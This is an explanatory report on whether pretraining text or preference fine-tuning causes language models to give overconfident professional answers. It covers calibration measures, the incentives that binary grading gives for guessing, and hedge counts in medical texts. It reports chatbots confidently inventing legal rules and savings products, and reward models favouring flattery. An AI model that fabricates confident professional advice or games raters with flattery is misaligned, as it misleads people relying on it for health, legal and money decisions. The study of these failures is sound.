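# Pretraining Text and Preference Fine-Tuning as Sources of Overconfident Professional Answers from Language Models

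## What an overconfident answer is and how a chat model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on these models, and many people now ask these chatbots questions they would once have asked a doctor, a lawyer or a financial adviser. An answer is overconfident when it conveys more certainty than its chance of being right warrants.

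In a medical example, The Guardian tested Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results, on health questions and showed the results to charities and medical experts. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A director at Pancreatic Cancer UK called that advice "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could be dangerous, Search Engine Journal reported in January 2026. Google replied that many of the newspaper's examples were based on incomplete screenshots.

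*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 scenarios from Indian contract law. In one, a seller breaks a contract, and the buyer, without giving written notice, hires someone else to complete the deal and sues for the cost. The statute requires at least 30 days' written notice. Perplexity's answer cited a "7-day cure period" that does not exist.

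The financial case comes from a British consumer organisation. Its researchers asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an Isa, a UK tax-free savings account, deliberately overstating the £20,000 limit. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT missed the error and confidently gave advice that risked breaching tax rules. Copilot also missed it, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure.

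Error rates vary a lot with the model and the question. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* describes an audit in which researchers sent 250 medical prompts to five chatbots in February 2025. They judged half the responses problematic, found the answers consistently confident, and counted two refusals. But they had written the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and newer models have come out since. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a 2026 study of answers about a wrist injury, found an inaccurate or misleading statement in 8 of 44 responses, none of them from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. In a 2026 Which? test of 15 questions about money, ChatGPT still made up a savings product, and Copilot and Google gave capital gains tax rates that had lapsed in October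 2024.

A more accurate model can still be overconfident. A model that is right nine times in ten but always conveys complete certainty is overconfident, though less so than one that sounds just as certain and is right six times in ten.

### From text predictor to assistant

Where the overconfidence comes from is in dispute, and the dispute turns on the stages in which developers make a chat model.

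Pretraining comes first and supplies most of what the model knows. Its data is a very large body of text: web pages, books, forum threads, papers, exam questions. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, written θ) so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the quantity to maximise as

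$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_0,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Truth does not appear in the formula. If a passage gives the wrong drug dose, the model scores best by predicting the wrong dose.

This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, warns that a base model "does not answer you". *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a worker who has shouted "I resign, effective immediately" at a manager, walked out, and wants to know whether that counts as resigning. GPT-2, a base model from 2019, continued with "I'm not sure" and some remarks about ten years at the company. This reads as more of the worker's own story, not as a hedged judgement about employment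 law. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model from 2023, opened with a disclaimer that it was not a lawyer and then gave general information. GPT-5.5 Pro, from 2026, assumed the worker was in California and wrote that the employer "may very likely" treat the outburst as an immediate resignation. The models also differ in size and data, so the example illustrates the effect of later training but does not isolate it.

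Many developers add a stage of late pretraining, also called mid-training, in which the model still learns to predict the next token but from a smaller, selected corpus. *SPT* (2026) followed this pattern in experiments on a small model with 360 million parameters. The selected text often includes question-answer pairs and instructions. A model can therefore learn the form of a confident answer before assistant training begins, and a model released as "base" may already have done so.

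Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which describes a published post-training recipe called Tülu 3, gives the objective as next-token prediction again. In *SPT*, the developers applied this objective only to the assistant's side of the conversation, so the model was trained to produce answers but not to predict questions. The model also learns to imitate the tone of the example answers.

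Preference fine-tuning changes the objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers that the model has produced to the same prompt, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains. Developers then train a second model, the reward model $r$, to predict those rankings. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the reward to the chance that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

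$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, and the chance rises as the reward of $y_1$ pulls ahead. The chat model $\pi$ then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same trade-off but doesn't use a reward model. It trains directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Both methods train the model towards answers that raters like, so a wrong answer that raters prefer to a correct one earns the higher reward. *What Broke & Why* adds that a reward model is itself a model and can mistakenly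 give high scores to flattery and padding.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the learned judge with a program. The data is a set of questions $q$ with known answers $a$. The model writes a response $o$, the program compares it with $a$, and training maximises the expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(o,a)\big],\qquad r(o,a)=1\text{ if the check passes, else }0$$

The Tülu 3 recipe in *OLMo-Detect* uses two sets of mathematics problems and a set of instructions whose completion a program can check. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) notes that the method has mostly been used in such formal settings. It would suit a multiple-choice bar question but not a client's question about whether to settle. In this basic form, the reward does not depend on confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer.

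The chat template is the markup that labels each stretch of text as the user's or the assistant's. It adds no training objective. Developers wrap the post-training examples in it, and the chatbot's software wraps each user's message in the same markup before passing it to the model, ending with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model still predicts the next token, but now as part of an assistant's reply. The labels also affect confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that chat-tuned models assign more confidence to an answer presented as their own output than to the same answer presented as the user's.

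### How a model shows confidence

Token-probability confidence is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability of the letter "C". For a longer answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, they multiply:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take its $T$-th root. It also depends on wording. A lawyer could phrase one correct point in twenty ways, and a model that spreads its probability over all twenty will give each a low probability, even if their combined probability is close to 1. For reasons like these, *I-CALM* (2026), a study of how to get models to withhold doubtful answers, used stated confidence instead.

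Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports when asked how sure it is. It is popular in tests of commercial products because anyone can get it from any chatbot, but it can be a poor guide to accuracy. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) asked models about Saudi and European data protection law and found that invented citations had a mean stated confidence of 0.91, compared with 0.95 for correct responses. Any cut-off that removed most of the invented citations would also remove most of the correct responses.

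Most users never ask for a numerical confidence level, so they see only the wording. A hedge such as "may" or "I think" weakens a claim, and a booster such as "clearly" strengthens it. A plain statement such as "The notice period is seven days" has neither, and readers tend to take it as certain. To compare wording with accuracy, researchers have to turn phrases into numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) did so with a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". In practice, readers may not notice such fine differences. In *But it sounded confident*, participants generally rated a medical chatbot as confident whether its phrasing was firm or tentative.

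Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, whether by admitting ignorance, asking for missing facts or pointing out that the question has no answer as it stands. Correcting the £25,000 in the Isa question would have been closely related. Whether a model abstains depends on policy as well as on knowledge. Escher and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than its older Claude Haiku 4.5, after the company had dropped legal advice from the hazards listed in its guidelines. The models differ in other ways too, but even an increase that large need not mean that the newer model was more confident about the law.

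These signals are only loosely related. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared stated confidence with a corrected form of token-probability confidence in four models and found a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4. Each measure helped predict when a model would abstain, even after the analysis controlled for the other.

The same answers can look well calibrated on one signal and overconfident on another. Suppose a model answers 100 hard tax questions, assigns a probability of 0.6 to its chosen option each time, and gets 60 right. Its token probabilities match its accuracy. But when prompted for its confidence, it outputs 95% each time, which is 35 points too high. It also writes every answer as a plain statement and declines none. The signals can differ because the model predicts the digits of "95%" as tokens, influenced by the confidence ratings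 in its training data and the ones that training rewarded, and no step in the process copies the 0.6 into the stated figure.

Studies disagree about whether token confidence or stated confidence is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers stay the same. A claim that some stage of training "made the model overconfident" is hard to assess unless it specifies which kind of confidence is meant.

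### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

$$P(\text{answer is correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p$$

A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer can only be right or wrong.

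Researchers cannot check every exact value of $p$ with a finite set of answers, so they sort the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses ten. For each bin $B_m$, researchers compute the share of correct answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few answers.

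Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the picture to one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the $N$ answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Take 100 invented bar-exam answers. The model gives 60 of them with 90% confidence and gets 42 right, which is 70%. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 right, which is 55%. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so

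$$\mathrm{ECE}=0.6\times0.20+0.4\times0.05=0.12+0.02=0.14$$

The vertical bars in the formula throw away the sign of each gap. Two more invented models with the same ECE show what goes missing:

| Model | Higher-confidence group | Lower-confidence group | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (above) | 60 answers at 90%, 42 right | 40 answers at 60%, 22 right | 78% | 64% | 0.14 |
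| B | 60 answers at 70%, 54 right | 40 answers at 55%, 24 right | 64% | 78% | 0.14 |
| C | 50 answers at 90%, 38 right | 50 answers at 60%, 37 right | 75% | 75% | 0.14 |

Model A is overconfident in both groups, and model B is underconfident in both. Model C is overconfident when its confidence is highest and underconfident otherwise. The signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy, is +14 points for A and −14 for B, so its sign shows the direction of the error. For C the gap is zero because the errors cancel. To show overconfidence, a study needs to report the signed gap or the reliability diagram alongside the ECE.

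The signed gap also separates sounding sure from being overconfident. In the Indian contract law test, ChatGPT reported the highest average confidence, 9.4 out of 10, and was right 88.3% of the time. Meta AI averaged 9.1 and was right 68.3% of the time. If those scores are read as percentages, the gap is about 6 points for ChatGPT and 23 for Meta AI. Meta AI gave all 19 of its wrong answers a confidence score of 9 or 10. John and colleagues caution that their prompt cast the chatbot as a senior judge and required a definitive verdict, which may have raised the scores.

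ECE has another weakness, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out: a model can bring it close to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. If model A attached 64% to all 100 answers, its ECE would be zero, and a user would learn nothing about which answers to doubt. The Brier score guards against this. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat p_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

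$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Model A scores 0.25, no better than if it had reported 50% confidence in every answer. Reporting 64% for every answer would lower the score to about 0.230. Reporting accurate figures of 70% and 55% for the two groups would lower it to 0.225, because those figures also give some information about which answers are more likely to be right. However, the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so a newer model may score lower only because it answers more questions correctly. The score also does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

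### The two explanations

One explanation for overconfidence is that models learn it from their pretraining text. Textbooks, web pages, forums and exam questions mostly state answers without expressing doubt, so a model that learns to predict such text learns to sound certain. On this account, later training only preserves this tendency in the assistant.

The rival explanation is that post-training causes the overconfidence. On this account, the base model's confidence matches its accuracy fairly well until developers train it to imitate assured answers, to write what raters prefer and to always give an answer that can be graded.

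## Turning the two explanations into predictions

Under certain conditions, a well-trained base model should have calibrated token probabilities even if its training text rarely hedges, because next-token training penalises putting too much probability on an answer. This is a theoretical objection to the pretraining explanation, but it applies only to confidence measured by token probabilities. It doesn't apply to how the model words an answer or whether it answers or declines.

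### Why next-token training should calibrate probabilities

Maximising the pretraining objective is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$ per token. Suppose a base model completes many sentences that begin "The first-line treatment for this condition is", and puts 80% on its favourite answer every time. In fresh text, the favourite comes next only 60% of the time. Counting all other answers together, the loss per sentence is

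$$-0.6\ln 0.8-0.4\ln 0.2\approx 0.778$$

Now cut the 80% to 60% and share the freed probability among the other answers in proportion. The loss falls to

$$-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.673$$

A model can make this gain without medical knowledge, simply by lowering its confidence. The loss is smallest at 60% because cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency.

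*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for yes-or-no predictions. With a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its output probabilities (turning every 80% into 60%, say) lowers the expected loss. A perfectly calibrated predictor can still be far from the best possible one. For example, a model with little knowledge of medicine can be perfectly calibrated as long as its probabilities stay suitably far from 0% and 100%.

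The same paper shows two ways the argument can fail. First, the model may be unable to express the correction. Błasiok and colleagues construct a case in which logistic regression, a simple method that minimises cross-entropy, ends up badly miscalibrated because the curve it fits has the wrong shape for the data. Second, the model may have a low loss on its training data but a higher loss on new data, which is the loss that matters for calibration. Earlier image classifiers were trained on small datasets until they fitted them almost exactly, and were poorly calibrated. Many language models pass through their huge pretraining corpus only once, which keeps their loss on new data close to their training loss.

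Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the idea to text. Let $\hat p$ be the model's distribution, $p$ the distribution of the training text, and $T$ the set of texts to which the model gives more than some fixed probability. Multiply the probability of everything in $T$ by a factor $s$, then rescale so that the total is 1 again. At $s=1$ the loss changes at the rate

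$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|_{s=1}=\hat p(T)-p(T)$$

If $T$ holds the favourite answers in the treatment example, the slope is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so a small cut in $s$ lowers the loss. Training should remove the gap in any class of models flexible enough to approximate this rescaling. Kalai and colleagues point out that this is a weak form of calibration. It checks one threshold, while ECE checks many levels of confidence, and a model that gave every text the same probability would pass.

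Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that even calibrated models make mistakes, and the 2025 paper extends their result to prompted models. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. These wrong answers need not be overconfident. A model with no information about a birthday can give each date a probability of 1/365, and those probabilities are calibrated even though whichever date it outputs is almost certainly wrong.

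Longer answers need a further step because they can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 answers about the capital of France name Paris, confidence is 70%. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of the form "where confidence is 70%, scale down the probability of every string in the largest group" would reduce the loss.

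It is less certain whether training finds such corrections, because a model writes one token at a time. To make all Paris-type answers less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities of its first word, before it has written any of the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration only if the model was trained with cross-entropy loss, the questions resemble its training text, and it can predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone, though it doesn't have to predict which answer is correct.

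They tested that last condition by training a small add-on to Qwen2.5 base models to output the eventual answer immediately. On school mathematics problems, the better the add-on predicted a model's answers, the better calibrated the model tended to be. Only the link between calibration and loss has been fully proved. The other steps are supported by proofs of weaker claims and by experiments. In those experiments, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated.

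A question such as "Which drug is first-line for this infection?" probably meets the conditions. A tax computation, or a contract dispute that turns on several facts in sequence, probably doesn't, because the model has to write out the steps to reach its answer. In such cases the model can be either overconfident or underconfident. On the school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a small plurality of the samples.

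The training loss measures agreement with text, which can be outdated or mistaken. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, a "fact" is any statement that the source documents could contain. A base model trained mostly on old web pages could therefore put high probability on a lapsed tax rate, and the loss would not correct it. Nakkiran and colleagues also exclude TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, from their prediction. So pretraining can inflate probabilities, but on a limited class of questions.

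### Calibrated probabilities and flat sentences

Imagine a base model that has read only flat textbook sentences about a group of conditions, all of the form "The treatment of choice is drug A." For a new case it gives drug A 60%, drug B 30% and drug C 10%, and over many such cases these figures match how often each drug is right. The probability of a sentence is the probability of the drug multiplied by the probability of the wording given that drug, so the loss splits into two parts:

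$$-\log p(\text{drug},\text{wording})=-\log p(\text{drug})-\log p(\text{wording}\mid\text{drug})$$

The first part is lowest when the model gives drugs A, B and C their correct probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The second is lowest when the model words its claims as the text does, which is always without hedging. Writing "Drug B may be the treatment of choice" would raise the second part without lowering the first. So the model writes an equally unhedged sentence whether sampling selects drug A, B or C. If it names drug A every time, it is right in 60 cases out of 100, and a reader who takes plain statements as certain overestimates its accuracy by 40 percentage points, even though the model's probabilities are calibrated.

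Adding hedged text to the corpus would not necessarily fix this. An author's "may" usually reflects doubt about the evidence, whereas a model is often uncertain for other reasons, such as that a fact appeared only once in its training data. The treatment for a rare enzyme deficiency may be well established, in which case textbooks state it flatly, and a model that has barely learned it will imitate the flat sentence. Hedged text should teach a model to hedge where authors hedge. Some questions are hard for everyone, so the model would sometimes hedge where it is likely to be wrong, but the overlap could be small. Adding examples of "I don't know" would not necessarily help either, because the bound that Kalai and colleagues derive still implies errors when the training data contain many abstentions.

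Neither theory covers tone. Kalai and colleagues deal with what a model asserts, and mention hedging only as one of several other ways to signal uncertainty. Nakkiran and colleagues exclude stated confidence, which can be much worse calibrated than token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured both in six base models. The expected calibration error was 0.04 to 0.10 for answer-letter probabilities and 0.17 to 0.52 for stated percentages.

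### Why rewards and grades favour guessing

Preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable answers train a model to maximize a reward, so the cross-entropy argument no longer applies. Suppose that in the three-drug example a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0. A model that picks drugs in proportion to its probabilities averages 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 points, while one that always picks drug A averages 0.60. Reward training therefore pushes the model's probability of picking drug A towards 100%, although drug A is right only 60% of the time.

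The KL penalty holds this back. With average reward $r$ for each answer, the best trade-off is

$$\pi(\text{drug})\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{drug})\,e^{r(\text{drug})/\beta}$$

With β = 1, drug A ends up at about 68%, and with β = 0.1 at about 97%. How overconfident the model becomes therefore depends on β, which developers choose. A reward model that favours confident-sounding answers would add to the effect. Nakkiran and colleagues are more cautious, claiming only that their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training but does not rule it out.

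If the loss argument is right, supervised fine-tuning should harm calibration less, because it keeps the cross-entropy loss. But Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BaseCal* that every post-training stage they examined in the open model Olmo 2 worsened calibration. This may be because fine-tuning sets are small and differ from the test questions, which would weaken two of the conditions the argument depends on.

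Abstention depends on the value of a refusal compared with a guess. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of naming the correct filing deadline expects 0.3 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance. Even a 1% guess beats a refusal. If each error costs $L$ points, a guess that is right with probability $p$ is worth

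$$p-(1-p)L$$

With a penalty of 1, the 30% guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and "I don't know" wins. Answering pays when the expression is above zero. Rearranging gives $p(1+L)>L$, and so

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. For the 30% guess, any penalty above about 0.43 makes declining the better choice.

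The journal version of the argument, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how much the scoring rule can matter. They gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
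| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

Under the ordinary prompt, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, though a penalty of a tenth of a point per error would be enough to reverse their order. When Kalai and colleagues told the models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. This suggests that under the ordinary prompt GPT-5-mini mostly withheld guesses it could have made.

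The link from benchmarks to training is less certain than the arithmetic, because a benchmark score is not itself a training objective. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models, and that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed use right-or-wrong grading. In its basic form, reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses the same rule directly as its reward. Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt did not solve the problem. In tests from February 2026 with stated penalties of 3 and 9, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

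This argument also does little to explain tone, because a grader that checks only for the right answer gives "possibly drug B" the same mark as "drug B". If post-training removes hedges, the more likely causes are the example answers the model imitates and the preferences of raters.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations could each be right about a different kind of confidence, so we should also consider a mixed explanation, in which pretraining produces unhedged wording and roughly calibrated probabilities, and post-training then inflates those probabilities and changes how often the model declines to answer.

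| Evidence | Pretraining text is the cause | Post-training is the cause | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of source text | Mostly plain statements; fields with flatter text get flatter answers | No particular tone; chat answers sound surer than the text | Mostly plain statements; chat answers may sound surer still |
| Base-model calibration | Already overconfident, at least where the text repeats errors | Close to calibrated; the gap opens later | Close to calibrated; the gap opens later |
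| Base-model hedging | As rare as in the text, and little changed by post-training | More common than in the chat-tuned model, especially on doubtful answers | As rare as in the text and a poor guide to accuracy; post-training may change the rate |
| Abstention | Rare in both base and chat-tuned models | Falls when training rewards guesses; rises when errors cost points | Rare in the base model; post-training moves it up or down |
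| Continued pretraining on professional text | Tone follows the new text and survives later post-training | Little lasting change | Tone follows the new text; probabilities stay near calibrated until post-training |
| Data tracing | Confident answers trace to textbooks, web pages, forums and exam questions | Confident answers trace to example answers and preference data | Tone traces to pretraining text, inflated probabilities to post-training data |

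A well-calibrated base model would be strong evidence against the claim that pretraining text inflates probabilities in general, but not against the claim that the text sets the tone, as the drug example shows. The second claim would be damaged if professional sources hedged often while chat-tuned models rarely did, or if an assistant's tone stayed the same after its base model had trained further on heavily hedged text.

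The post-training explanation would be weaker if base models had signed gaps as large as those of their chat-tuned versions. It would also be weaker, but only as an account of wording, if base models answered the same questions with as little hedging. A lasting change in tone from continued pretraining would be more direct evidence against it, because developers would have changed the text while keeping the post-training recipe the same.

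The mixed explanation is harder to refute because it can accommodate many results by attributing more of the overconfidence to one stage or the other. It still predicts that a base model's hedges will be a poor guide to which answers are wrong, and that post-training will widen the gap between probability and accuracy. If either prediction failed, the mixed explanation would be wrong in this form. It makes the same prediction about base-model calibration as the post-training explanation, so only the evidence on wording, abstention and training data can separate the two.

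## Measuring how certain professional source texts sound

The pretraining explanation depends on models learning mostly from text that states answers without hedging. Writers express doubt and certainty partly through a limited set of words, so researchers can check this by counting those words. Most sentences in medicine and biology are unhedged, but there is little evidence that texts for the public are hedged less than research is.

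### How to count hedges and boosters

The simplest method uses two word lists and a search program. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, studied how chatbots judge personal disputes, they listed hedges such as "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and boosters such as "clearly" and "definitely". For each explanation that a chatbot gave, they calculated

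$$\text{net stance}=\frac{\text{boosters}-\text{hedges}}{\text{words}}\times 100$$

The 20-word sentence "The drug clearly lowers blood pressure, but it may not suit older patients, and perhaps not those with kidney disease" has one booster ("clearly") and two hedges ("may" and "perhaps"). Its net stance is therefore 1 − 2 = −1 per 20 words, or −5 per 100 words. Linguists who study longer texts often report hedges and boosters separately, as rates per thousand words.

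The program needs rules about what counts as a match. Without word boundaries, a search for "may" also finds "maybe". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva discarded a marker if a negation such as "not" or "never" appeared in the three words before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster. It doesn't count as a hedge either, though it arguably should. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, used a much longer list in which some entries contain others, so they subtracted the overlaps. Otherwise every "impossible" would also have counted as "possible".

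Such rules can't determine what a word means in its sentence. "Patients may drink water before the scan" gives permission and expresses no doubt. If a judge quotes a witness as "certain" and then rejects the testimony, the word still counts as a booster, even though the judge hasn't expressed certainty. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left quotations in because chatbots rarely quoted in their data, but court judgments quote often. The verb "indicate" is also ambiguous, since it can introduce a fact or an inference. *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles* gives one sentence in which an empty table cell "indicates" that a query was not used, which is a fact, and another in which a missing protein "indicates" how a signal works, which is an inference.

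The same word can also express uncertainty more often in one kind of text than in another. For *The BioScope corpus*, Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008) had linguists mark every speculative word in a collection of medical and biological texts. "Or" expressed uncertainty 98% of the time in radiology reports, as in "viral or reactive airways disease", but only 9% of the time in abstracts of biology papers.

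Careful studies check search hits by hand. Shen and Tao (2021), in *Stance markers in English medical research articles and newspaper opinion columns*, searched for 450 items, including 154 hedges and 215 boosters, and both read each hit in context. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva read 200 uses of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", which they had considered listing as hedges. None was a hedge, so they dropped all three words. Human readers don't fully agree either. The two BioScope annotators scored between 78 and 84 for agreement on which words were hedges, where 100 is perfect agreement.

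Published lists of hedges and boosters also disagree. Ulmer and colleagues count "likely" as a booster, but Shen and Tao count it as a hedge. Ulmer and colleagues count "should" as a booster, while Shen and Tao treat it as a sign of attitude and van Nuenen and Sachdeva leave it out. Rates based on different lists are therefore hard to compare.

Net stance has a more basic flaw as a measure of overconfidence, because a page of only plain statements scores zero, and so does a page with ten hedges and ten boosters. A study should therefore also report the share of sentences with no marker. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, treated "no hedge" as its own category and used a language model instead of a word list to find the markers. In a hand check of 300 samples, 97% of the markers the model found were real, and it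 missed none. But those samples were short chatbot answers, and a long court judgment would be a harder test.

### Medicine

Shen and Tao compared 52 research articles from seven leading journals with 175 opinion columns from *The New York Times*. All were about COVID-19 and appeared between January and April 2020, and each set came to nearly 190,000 words. Vincze and colleagues counted sentences instead of words:

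| Kind of text | Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research articles (Shen and Tao) | 13.5 per 1,000 words | 9.7 per 1,000 words |
| Newspaper opinion columns (Shen and Tao) | 20.3 per 1,000 words | 17.3 per 1,000 words |
| Radiology reports (Vincze and colleagues) | in 13.4% of sentences | not counted |
| Biology papers, full text (Vincze and colleagues) | in 19.4% of sentences | not counted |
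| Biology papers, abstracts (Vincze and colleagues) | in 17.7% of sentences | not counted |

The columns had about 50% more hedges than the research articles, though they should have had fewer if writing for the public stated things more flatly than research does. Some of these hedges were approximators, such as "about" and "around" in front of a number, but the columns still had more hedges when these were excluded (14.1, against 10.7 in the articles). The columns also had far more boosters, so their balance was slightly less cautious, with 1.2 hedges for every booster against 1.4 in the research articles.

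This is weak evidence about medical writing in general. Shen and Tao suggest that the lack of evidence about COVID-19 made writers more tentative, so articles on a well-understood disease might hedge less. An opinion column also has little in common with a hospital's page for patients. The booster counts need care too, because the most frequent booster in the research articles was "high", which seems a doubtful sign of certainty.

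The BioScope figures better support the idea that models learn from unhedged text. In every group, including research papers, more than four in five sentences were unhedged, so a base model that imitated any of these texts would mostly write plain statements. However, many of the unhedged sentences in these texts only record undisputed facts, such as a patient's age. In the radiology reports, the radiologist's impression had more hedges than the patient's history, and it is closer to what a user wants from a chatbot.

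Radiology reports, which are casework, had about 0.19 hedges per sentence, and full scientific papers had about 0.27. Comparing by sentence is misleading, though, because sentences in scientific papers are much longer. If the average radiology sentence is less than 70% as long as the average sentence in a paper, the radiologists hedged more per word.

Neither study examined textbooks, clinical guidelines or web pages for patients, which matter most to the pretraining explanation. A fair test would compare how different kinds of text state the same claim. Researchers could take the recommended first treatment for 200 conditions, find where a trial report, a guideline, a textbook and a patient page each state it, and record whether the sentence has a hedge, a booster or neither. This would avoid comparing a paper's speculative discussion with a textbook's list of symptoms. Guidelines would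 need their own counting rules, because many use "we recommend" for strong advice and "we suggest" for weaker advice, and a general list of hedges might count "suggest" as doubt about a fact.

Such a test should also record the writer's native language and academic field. *Some linguistic and pragmatic considerations affecting science reporting in English* reports that scientists who are not native speakers of English write more assertively and use fewer hedges in their manuscripts. *Intuition-Talk* cites studies that place philosophy among the fields that hedge most.

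### Law and finance

Neither the medical figures nor general word lists apply to law and finance. Ulmer and colleagues list "conviction", "evidence" and "guarantee" as boosters and "doubt", "contested" and "speculative" as hedges. Unmodified, the list would classify a criminal conviction and a loan guarantee as signs of certainty, and a contested divorce and a speculative-grade bond as signs of doubt. "Beyond reasonable doubt", a very demanding standard of proof, would probably count as a hedge.

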